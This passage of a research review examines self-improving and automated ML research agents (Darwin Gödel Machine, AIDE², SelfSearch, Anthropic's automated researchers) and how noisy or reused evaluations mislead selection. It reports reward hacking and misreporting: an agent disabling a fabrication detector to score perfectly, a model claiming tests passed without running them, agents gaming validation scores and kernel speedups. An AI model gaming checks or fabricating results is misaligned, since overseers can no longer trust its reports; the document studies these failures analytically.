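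Across 153 runs with 18 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, reducing the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726. The human record is 2,600. Most models found similar ideas, but weaker ones abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed. Stronger ones tried borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when the result seemed worth confirming. They also removed earlier changes one at a time to see which still helped, which eliminates useless changes that were accepted by luck.

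Agents can sometimes correct a noisy evaluator. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an agent working on a cooperation game found that identical settings scored 295 on one set of five seeds and 100 on another, so it raised the number of seeds to eight and then 12. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) leaves less to the agent's judgement. After the search ends, an audit measures the seed noise, retests the winner on fresh seeds with a fixed margin and prunes the winner's individual edits.

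### One validation set, used hundreds of times

Rerunning with new seeds does not reveal whether a change just happens to suit the particular text in the validation set. That text is the same in every run, so the advantage appears every time. The risk grows when later candidates are based on earlier scores.

Suppose a validation set contains 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and 700 programs answer them at random. The best program will score about 51.6%. A majority vote of the roughly 350 programs that scored above 50% will score about 56% on the same questions, but still 50% on new ones. Each score carries a little information about the correct answers, and the vote combines that information. A larger validation set is a good defence, since with a million questions the vote would score only 50.6%. Labels can leak in a similar way through a scoring service, as in Anthropic's experiment with automated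 researchers.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed that using a holdout set to choose features can inflate the accuracy measured on it. They generated data with 10,000 random features and labels unrelated to any of them, then used a holdout set to help choose 500 features. The resulting classifier was 63% accurate on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

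Their fix puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. For each question, it compares the answers from the training data and the holdout. If they roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise it returns the holdout answer with random noise added, and counts the question against a fixed limit. The analyst can ask a great many questions, because only those where the training answer was misleading count toward the limit.

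Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler mechanism for competition leaderboards in *The Ladder*. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by at least a set step, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that step. With a step of 0.002 and a best loss of 0.980, a submission that scores 0.979 gets 0.980 back, and one that scores 0.9768 gets 0.976. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the reported best score grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

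Autoresearch also keeps only improvements, but it accepts improvements of any size and shows the agent the exact score of every run, including rejected ones. Hiding those scores would reduce overfitting, but it would also remove the graded feedback that helps the agent tell a near miss from a bad idea.

### How much damage reuse does in practice

Evidence from image classification suggests that fears of overfitting to a reused test set were exaggerated, at least for human researchers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original collection procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose old test sets the field had reused for years (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test, but the models kept nearly the same ranking, and a gain on the old test usually came with a larger gain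 on the new one. If researchers had been overfitting to the old test, the newer models should have lost some of their advantage on the new one.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020) later attributed most of the ImageNet drop to noise in how the new images were matched with the old ones. After they corrected for it, a typical drop of 11.7 points shrank to 3.6. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019) found little sign of serious overfitting in more than a hundred contests on Kaggle.

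Automated loops with small validation sets have done worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. After the first rewrite, most proposed rewrites made the instructions worse. When the loop reused 16 validation questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions, and the gap fell to 1 to 5 points with 256 validation questions. Autoresearch scores far more text, so lucky seeds are probably a bigger problem there than overfitting to the validation set.

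Hu and Tang also found that, over whole runs, stricter acceptance rules did no better than keeping any change that improved the score. This is an objection to relying on margins, because a rule that rejects lucky changes also rejects some good ones. But the finding doesn't justify trusting the winner's score. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

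A control can show how much of an apparent gain comes from the measurement itself. *Phantom Gains* (2026) applied a common statistic for newly acquired abilities to a model that had not trained, and got 0.28. Renaming a variable is the same kind of control, and anyone running autoresearch could include a few such changes in each session.

### Research agents on MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests whether AI agents can win medals in past Kaggle competitions. An agent writes and improves many solutions, scores them on validation data and submits one for the held-out test. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., 2025) measured how often selecting by validation score picks the wrong solution. Choosing the final submission by its test score instead raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, as reported in *AIRA_2* (2026).

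*AIRA_2* gives two main reasons for the gap. Agents sometimes gamed their self-reported validation scores, and they used the same validation data both to guide the search and to choose the winner. Random data splits also added noise, so a worse solution could win because of a lucky split.

The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what better selection could gain, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck. If two equally good solutions each had an independent 50% chance of a medal, picking the one with the better test score would win a medal 75% of the time, while a rule that didn't use the test scores could win no more than 50% of the time.

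In *FML-bench* (2026), a set of 18 machine-learning research tasks, agents see only validation scores while they search. The framework then tests the version with the best validation score once on held-out data. This gives a fair estimate of the chosen version's performance, but the choice still depends on scores the agent could see and optimise. AIDE² addresses this weakness by selecting on private scores.

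## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents selected by a coding benchmark

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each candidate is a coding agent that edits a copy of its own code, and a coding benchmark scores the result. The language model inside the agent keeps the same weights, so only the agent harness changes. In autoresearch, by contrast, the agent rewrites a language model's training code but never its own.

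### From proof to test scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber (2003) proposed in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, code, environment and utility function, which defines success. It then searches for a rewrite together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement when waiting would be better.

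A proof ensures that an improvement isn't due to luck, but it doesn't correct for anything the utility function leaves out, so a machine with a badly chosen utility function would get provably better at the wrong thing. In practice, useful changes to real AI systems rarely come with proofs, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool for running tests, which might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another, so the only way to find out whether it helps is to try it.

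Some early self-modifying programs left that judgement to a person. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and prune the bad rules. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark instead.

### One round

The archive starts with one simple agent. It has a tool for running shell commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole. In each round, the loop picks a parent at random, using these weights:

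```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(-10 × (score - 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)
```

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that scores 20%. So even weak agents keep some chance of becoming parents.

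Next, OpenAI's o1 diagnoses a task the parent failed, using the parent's log and the task's private tests, which the parent never saw while working on the task. Zhang and colleagues describe this step as the parent analysing its own logs, but o1 is a separate model in their implementation. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent then makes the change, and the result is the child.

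The loop tests the child in stages. On SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from Python projects, the child first tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. It gets a further 140 only if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. (Sixty tasks cost about $350, so it matters which agents get the longer test.)

The loop archives any child that runs and can still edit code. Unlike autoresearch, it doesn't require a child to beat its parent. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents or storing children.

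### Results from 2025

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks weren't unusually easy. Part of the best agent's 38.0% probably came from luck or a good fit with those tasks.

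A human engineer might have made many of the changes. Some let the agents view part of a file and replace a single passage, and others let them make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Two ancestors of the top-scoring SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed:

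| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive is a weak comparison, because it builds on the latest agent even when that agent is worse than its parent. The last row is a fairer test of the archive, and there the benefit is 8 to 10 points. Most of the gain doesn't need self-improvement, since the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points when the original agent made every change (second row).

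Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the differences are probably not just noise. But the versions ran for the same number of rounds at different costs. A SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run of either of the first two reduced versions cost about $10,000. The full system's advantage might shrink if the cheaper versions ran for more rounds on the same budget.

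Tests outside the search give the best evidence that the agents really improved. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. It also worked with other models, with scores rising from 19.0% to 59.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% for o3-mini. An agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them.

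The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It more than doubled its score with o3-mini, the model used to score it during the search, but gained only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench it scored 24.5%, against 20.0% for the starting agent. Much of the improvement seems to have been specific to o3-mini.

The absolute scores are now badly dated. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from 50.8% on Polyglot with a small open model and reached 93.3%. Its system lets an agent compare its logs from two tasks, or its attempt with one by an agent from another lineage, before it decides what to change.

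### Does a better score mean a better self-improver?

Zhang and colleagues rely on the explicit assumption that agents scoring higher on coding benchmarks should also be better at modifying themselves, because modifying an agent is a coding task. The benchmark score is then a proxy for both an agent's coding skill and its promise as a parent of new agents.

The experiment with the original agent supports the assumption on average. When improved agents made the changes, 51.3% of their children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. But the assumption covers only part of the process. *Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up that also lets agents rewrite the improvement procedure, points out that the step that generates instructions for each change was handcrafted and fixed, so agents could not improve it however good they became at coding.

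A harder test is whether the score identifies agents whose descendants will do well. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's score in completed searches with the best result among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores, the correlation was between 0.285 and 0.406, depending on the benchmark and the weighting, so an agent's score accounted for at most about a sixth of the variation in its descendants' best results.

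A score from 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points, and noise of that size weakens any correlation. Agents with more descendants also have more chances to produce a very good one. The finding therefore doesn't show that coding and self-modification are separate skills, but it matters for the search whatever its cause, because the loop has to choose parents using the same noisy scores.

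### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools an agent's test results with those of all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. Suppose two agents have each taken 10 tests and their descendants have taken 20:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 6 of 20 | 40% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 13 of 20 | 57% |

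Agent A has the better score itself, but B is probably the better parent, so the system usually picks B. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that the pooled results make plausible, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. Agents with few results have a wide range, so they are still sometimes chosen. After every test, the system also decides whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one, so an agent that keeps failing doesn't use up a fixed quota of tests.

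Wang and colleagues found that pooled scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.87 with the descendants' best results, after they removed the results most directly tied to the answer. With 800 task evaluations for each method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used much less computation, 517 processor-hours against 1,231, though part of that reduction came from running tests and modifications in parallel.

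A longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the same agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1%. Most of the gain therefore transferred to unseen tasks, though it fell from 8.2 points to 5.3.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) compared descendant-based selection with selection by the parent's own score, using two models, two benchmarks and twelve runs of each method. Descendant-based selection scored 0.9 to 3.6 points higher on held-out tasks in all four settings. However, although the two methods had equal budgets, the parent-score method used most of its evaluations on preliminary calibration and then tested only 24 children, while the descendant-based method tested 144 or 176. The larger number of children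 could explain the whole difference in scores.

Pooling also doesn't correct faults in the benchmark. If one agent inflates its score, the inflated results count towards all its ancestors, and the loop will produce more new agents from the whole family.

### A detector used as a fitness function

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues saw an agent win with a false score. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes fabricated tool use by writing a command and a plausible result as ordinary text. For example, it would report that all tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers wrote a detector for these fabrications and used it as the fitness function, with a top score of 2.0. They ran the loop for 150 rounds and checked each agent on three tasks.

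One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the problem, for example by removing fabricated results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications without fixing the underlying fault. It stopped the detector from registering the fabrications, although its instructions ruled this out. A loop that returned its highest scorer would have chosen this agent over the one with the partial fix.

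A detector that is accurate in ordinary use can still make a poor fitness function, because ordinary use doesn't push agents towards the cases it misses. Once the search selects agents by the detector's score, a change can earn a perfect score by either curing the fault or hiding it, and the search will tend to find the easier way first. If one change in 1,000 cures the fault and one in 100 merely hides it, about ten out of every eleven perfect scores will be false, even if the detector almost never misses a fabrication by an agent that hasn't been selected for passing it.

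The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents while the agents modified themselves. They found that this made hacking less frequent but did not prevent it. AIDE² also hides the scores used for selection, while the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes, evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent. A second, different detector that plays no part in selection could give some warning of such hacking.

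### SelfSearch: improvement without a score

Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) removed the benchmark from the search in *SelfSearch*. An agent edits a copy of itself after reading records of earlier editing sessions, which include the reasoning, tool calls, errors and resulting code changes. The edited copy then carries out the next session. Two lineages run side by side for ten generations and read each other's records. One has instructions to add missing abilities, and the other to get better at changing course when a plan fails. Agents can run local checks on their edits, but they see no benchmark tasks or results. The search doesn't rank or discard agents, and Yang and colleagues took the last one in each lineage.

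They ran the search once with GPT-5.6 models and once with DeepSeek V4 models, then tested the four final agents on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT: start | GPT: final two | DeepSeek: start | DeepSeek: final two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 81.7% | 86.7%, 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3% | 60.0%, 58.3% | 68.3% | 66.7%, 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8% | 55.1%, 44.9% | 65.2% | 73.0%, 71.9% |

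Ten of the twelve results improved, one stayed the same and one fell. The searches cost $6.52 and $4.03. No benchmark guided the searches, so all the results come from held-out tests, and the agents had no score to exploit during the search.

This may have worked partly because the starting agent had obvious gaps. It was adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent and, like it, could only overwrite whole files. Within two generations, both GPT lineages had added a tool for replacing an exact passage, a change the Darwin Gödel Machine had also found using benchmark scores. A capable model can identify a clumsy tool from the trouble it has using it. It is less clear that editing records would reveal weaknesses that don't show up during editing.

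Yang and colleagues also found that SelfSearch did about as well as two searches guided by scores, at lower cost. But those searches scored each agent on only ten tasks, so one lucky success raised an agent's score by ten points. On SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek, SelfSearch beat the better of the two by one task out of 110. The comparison suggests that a very noisy score adds little to the search, but it doesn't show that scores are unnecessary.

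People and benchmarks still did some of the evaluating. The researchers had refined the agents' instructions by reading records of pilot searches, though without running benchmarks. One DeepSeek agent had become worse on SWE-bench Multilingual while the other had improved by five points, but only the tests at the end showed this, so a user could not have known from the search alone which of the two to keep.

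## AIDE²: selecting agents by scores they cannot see

Unlike SelfSearch, AIDE² keeps a benchmark in the search, but the agents cannot see the scores used to select among them. Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, announced the system in July 2026 and published a full paper in September.

### Two loops and two scores

The inner loop is a research agent that receives code and a metric, such as a program that trains an image classifier and a script that measures the classifier's accuracy. The agent repeatedly edits the code to raise a public score, and when its budget runs out, it chooses one solution to return.

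The outer loop tries to improve that agent's code. In each round, a second agent reads the earlier agents' code and grades, then rewrites the best agent so far, called the incumbent. The rewritten agent works through a fixed set of tasks, guided only by public scores. The evaluator then scores its solutions on private data and averages the results into a grade. If the grade beats the incumbent's, the rewritten agent becomes the new incumbent.

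A rewrite can change how the agent searches, what it remembers and which solution it returns, but not the rule for choosing between agents. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, competitive-programming puzzles and the design of agent harnesses. Srikanth and colleagues mixed these tasks to favour general improvements over tricks that suit one kind of task.

In the main AIDE² run, one agent did all the rewriting, unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where each parent modifies itself. The rewriter was Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents it rewrote used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model that did at least as well as more expensive ones on these tasks at the same budget.

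Earlier work at Weco shows why a public score isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues ran agents on ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest puzzles, and showed them scores from only some of the test cases. In 46.8% of the optimisations, the public score rose but the score on the full private set did not. Having the agent check whether it had cheated during its search did not reliably help. The rate was 44.1% with no review, 39.8% with reviews after a random 10% of steps, 42.7% after 15%, 53.6% after 20%, and 64.8% with a review after every public improvement.

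### Grading two agents

The grade is an average of private scores:

```
g(a) = [ r1(x1) + r2(x2) + ... + rT(xT) ] / T
```

Here a is the agent and T is the number of tasks. The agent returns solution x1 for task 1, and r1(x1) is that solution's score on the task's private data. In practice, the agent attempts each task several times and the evaluator averages the scores.

Suppose the incumbent has a grade of 0.70, and the outer loop tries two rewrites, agents P and Q, on three tasks. Agent P tests hundreds of tiny adjustments and returns whichever has the highest public score. Agent Q makes fewer adjustments and prefers solutions that do well on several subsets of the public data.

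| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, public score | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| P, private score | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Q, public score | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Q, private score | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

A loop that selected on public scores would keep P. AIDE² keeps Q and rejects P, because P's 0.67 is below the incumbent's 0.70. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had, like P, beaten the incumbent on the public score.

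The grade doesn't directly penalise overfitting. If P's private average had been 0.75, the loop would have selected it over Q despite the larger gap between its two scores. That seems right if the designers only want good solutions, but a user of the winning agent still can't trust the public scores it reports.

### Why every agent gets the same budget

Each task has a fixed budget in dollars, which pays for the agent's model calls and for running its solutions. Without a limit, a rewritten agent could raise its grade just by trying more often. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a good solution, ten attempts will find one 65% of the time and thirty will 96% of the time. An agent that made thirty attempts would look like a better researcher only because it spent more. Under a fixed budget, it can make more attempts only by making each one cheaper.

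The final agent did this by shortening its prompts. The starting agent's prompts for new solutions contained the code and output of every earlier attempt. If each attempt adds 2,000 tokens, the prompts for 100 attempts total about 10 million tokens. With a fixed 10,000-token summary instead, they would total 1 million. In later tests, the final agent's prompts ended up about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench.

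The budget also counted against ensembling, a popular technique in which an agent combines multiple answers. The outer-loop agent proposed several versions, but the loop kept none of them. The agent noted in its analyses that the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more search.

An agent selected at one budget might not be the best at another. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by raising the limit from $5 to $20 per run and trying three models. The final agent kept its advantage on ALE-Bench with all three. Its gains on MLE-bench were smaller, and there was no clear gain with Claude Fable 5. Part of the ALE-Bench advantage came from avoiding a simple failure, as 48 of the starting agent's runs stopped early because their prompts outgrew the model's context window.

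### The eight-day run

The main run ran unsupervised for eight days. The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while Weco's human-engineered agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues call this a sustained trend, but the number of acceptances is weak evidence for one. By the same calculation as for autoresearch, a loop that tried 99 useless changes would accept about 4.2 of them by luck, and the three runs accepted 4.3 on average. The gains may still be real, because many of the rewrites made the agent clearly worse, which leaves fewer chances to set a record by luck. Even so, the case for AIDE² has to depend on how well the final agent performs elsewhere.

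The starting agent always edited its highest-scoring solution. The final agent instead labels each new line of work with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite". At most steps it picks a strategy, favouring those with good results and those it has rarely tried, then improves the best solution with that label. Every five steps it also takes the best solution overall and continues it under a different strategy, so it can leave a dead end without starting again.

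### Four benchmarks outside the search

The private grade stopped being a held-out score once the loop used it to choose between agents. The winner of 100 comparisons on the same private data will usually look better than it is, as with any reused validation set. Information about the private data can also reach the agent indirectly. Suppose the private photographs for one task are unusually dark. The inner agent never sees them, but a rewrite that happens to make it brighten images will get a higher grade, so the loop will keep it. The outer-loop agent also reads the grades when it plans the next change.

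The grade can still show whether an agent's solutions carry over from the public data to the private data within a task. To find out whether the improvements carry over to new tasks, Srikanth and colleagues used four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
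| MLE-bench (average percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-bench (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, and on the first three the gain was more than three times its standard error. This is good evidence that the loop found real improvements. However, the starting agent was fairly easy to beat, because Weco had stripped it down from an older product and left it with a crude search and bloated prompts.

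The comparison between the final agent and the human-engineered agent is harder to interpret. They perform equally well on FML-bench, and the final agent leads by about one standard error on MLE-bench. Its lead on ALE-Bench is large and clear, but the human-engineered agent did no better there than the stripped-down one, so it was a weak baseline for that kind of problem.

The WeatherBench 2 result is the most surprising, because the search had included nothing like weather forecasting. The task was to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model. Both evolved agents found the same family of numerical changes in all three runs each, while the human-engineered agent found a comparable solution at most once. But this is a single task with three runs per agent, and an agent that reliably finds one trick may not have the same advantage on other scientific code.

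Weco also has a commercial interest in these results. Its chief executive, Jiang, is an author of the AIDE² paper and presents the company's platform in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. The platform writes code and runs evaluations in a loop, for uses from fraud detection to GPU kernels. Weco chose the selection tasks, the baseline and the external tests, so an independent replication would be very useful.

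### Fewer false speedups on kernels

Srikanth and colleagues also gave the agents a version of SpecBench's kernel test, which tries each kernel in a real training run. They used 38 pairs, each with a kernel and a model to train with it. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed in training or kept less than half its speedup there.

The rate was 55% (21 pairs) for the starting agent, 39% (15 pairs) for the agent from step 47 and 32% (12 pairs) for the final agent. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39% (15 pairs). If the pairs were independent and the agents equally prone to hacking, chance would produce a gap of nine pairs roughly one time in twenty, and a gap of three pairs about half the time. So the drop from the starting agent to the final one is probably real, but the final agent's lead over the human-engineered agent could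 easily be chance.

The figures have also changed between versions. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), which covers the July announcement, gives 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the final one and 42% for the human-engineered one. Out of 38 pairs, those would be 24, 13 and 16 pairs. The direction is the same in both versions, but the counts differ by one to three pairs, which is as large as the final agent's lead over the human-engineered one.

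A lower rate of false speedups could also mean that an agent found fewer speedups of any kind, because the denominator includes all 38 pairs. Counting the real speedups each agent found would show whether this is the explanation.

It is unclear which rewrites caused the fall. Every coding prompt in the final agent includes a reminder that a private test will score the solution, and the agent prompts the model again if it returns almost no code. Noqta also lists among the agent's defences against hacking a rule against choosing a solution with an abnormally high score. But when Srikanth and colleagues replayed that rule on the external benchmarks, they found it had never changed which solution the agent chose. Testing the final agent with each change removed in turn would show which ones matter.

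It is also unclear whether the fall would happen again, because the kernel results come from a single lineage. One plausible reason to expect it is that private grading favours agents that discount high public scores, and that tendency might carry over to kernels. Running the same kernel test on the winners of the other two runs would be an easy way to find out.

### The broken scoring script

One task's private scoring script crashed if a solution failed any test case, which made the solution fail all of them. The final agent includes a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the loop repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it.

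This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it sounds, because the defect made scores too low, so repairing it was also the best way to raise the grade. A defect that made scores too high would be a real test, because fixing it would lower the grade.

The patch may also have contributed to the rise in the grade. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and on one of them a solution passes nine of ten test cases. The broken script gives it 0 instead of 0.9, so the patch alone adds 0.045 to the agent's grade. The whole gain in the eight-day run was 0.075. (The real number of tasks may be different, and the external benchmarks don't depend on this script.)

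The patch also shows that the two scores were not fully separated. The inner agent could not see the private scores, but a change to its code altered how a private script ran. This change was harmless. Running the private scoring in a separate process that receives only the agent's finished solution would keep harmful changes from affecting it.

### Noise in both loops

Grading an agent is noisier than grading a kernel or a packing, because the agent's search differs each time and the score of the solution it finds can also vary. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single lucky grade can promote a worse agent, which every later rewrite builds on.

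Suppose the score from one attempt at one task varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 from the search and 0.05 from the scoring, or about 0.11 together. With 20 tasks and three attempts at each, the grade has a standard deviation of about 0.014. A rewrite that is truly 0.01 worse than the incumbent then has a 24% chance of getting a better grade, even if the incumbent's grade is accurate. Reducing that chance to about 2% requires 25 attempts per task instead of three. At $5 per attempt, this raises the cost of grading one rewrite from $300 to $2,500.

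The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by about this much, 0.011 each on average. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so some of the seven may have been useless or slightly harmful. The external results fit this, since the agent from step 47 did slightly better than the final agent on two of the four benchmarks, though within the margin of error.

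At least five of the rejected rewrites tried to correct for luck inside the inner agent, for example by returning the second-best solution when the top two were nearly tied. None beat the incumbent, but the best came within 0.007 of its score, so noise may have hidden a small benefit.

### Do improved agents make better improvers?

According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Weco's July announcement claimed "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement". Whether that is fair depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement. Each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next, but the same human-engineered agent made every rewrite in the main run, so the improved agents could not speed up the process that improved them.

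Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately, in what they call the ignition test. They had the step-47 agent and the human-engineered agent each try to improve the step-47 agent. Each made three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The step-47 agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but with only three runs on each side, they call the result inconclusive.

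More runs on these tasks might not settle the question. The eight-day run also finished at 0.778, so 0.78 may be near the limit of what Gemini 3 Flash can reach at this budget. If so, even a better improver could barely raise the score. A fairer test would use harder tasks and compare the resulting agents on outside benchmarks, which Srikanth and colleagues say would be too expensive.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that none has shown reliably accelerating improvement.

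The grade also leaves out much of what researchers do, because every task comes with a metric that someone has already chosen. A rewrite that made an agent better at choosing what to measure would not improve its AIDE² grade. MINT Research describes an experiment by Peter Kirgis and colleagues that provided no such metric. They gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents, which were not Weco's, managed the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

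## Anthropic's automated researchers: nine agents and one scoring service

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents worked on an open problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend. A remote service gave each attempt a single score, whereas Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents research questions without a metric. The agents' best score was about four times the human baseline, but they also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

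### Training on a weaker model's labels

The problem is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. It is a small-scale version of the difficulty people would have training AI systems more capable than themselves, where human judgements would be the weak labels.

The strong model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot in earlier training. Labels that are mostly right may be enough to specify the task, and the model can then answer some questions that its teacher gets wrong. But it may also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes.

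Burns and colleagues, who posed the problem in 2023, measured success by performance gap recovered, or PGR:

```
PGR = (student's accuracy - teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling - teacher's accuracy)
```

The student is the strong model after training on the weak labels. The ceiling is the accuracy the same model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student with 64.6% accuracy has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, a PGR of 0.23. A PGR of 0.97 would require 79.4% accuracy. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

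Because PGR is divided by the gap, a small change in accuracy has a larger effect on PGR when the gap is small. In this example, one point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05, but with a gap of only five points it would change PGR by 0.20.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with four billion as the student. These were small enough that each training run took less than two hours. The three tasks were to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred, whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and whether a piece of code was correct. The agents searched for methods on the chat task, and the researchers kept the other two to check whether the methods worked elsewhere.

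### The agents and their result

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code through a shared store. They had no fixed workflow. In development runs, a set sequence of planning, coding and training had worked worse because agents started full training runs before using small tests to check whether an idea made sense.

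The researchers removed the labels for the training and test data from the sandboxes. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions for the test questions to the remote service, which held the answers and returned the PGR. Agents could submit any number of times.

After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best PGR was 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The human baseline was 0.23, the best result two of the researchers got after spending seven days tuning four published methods.

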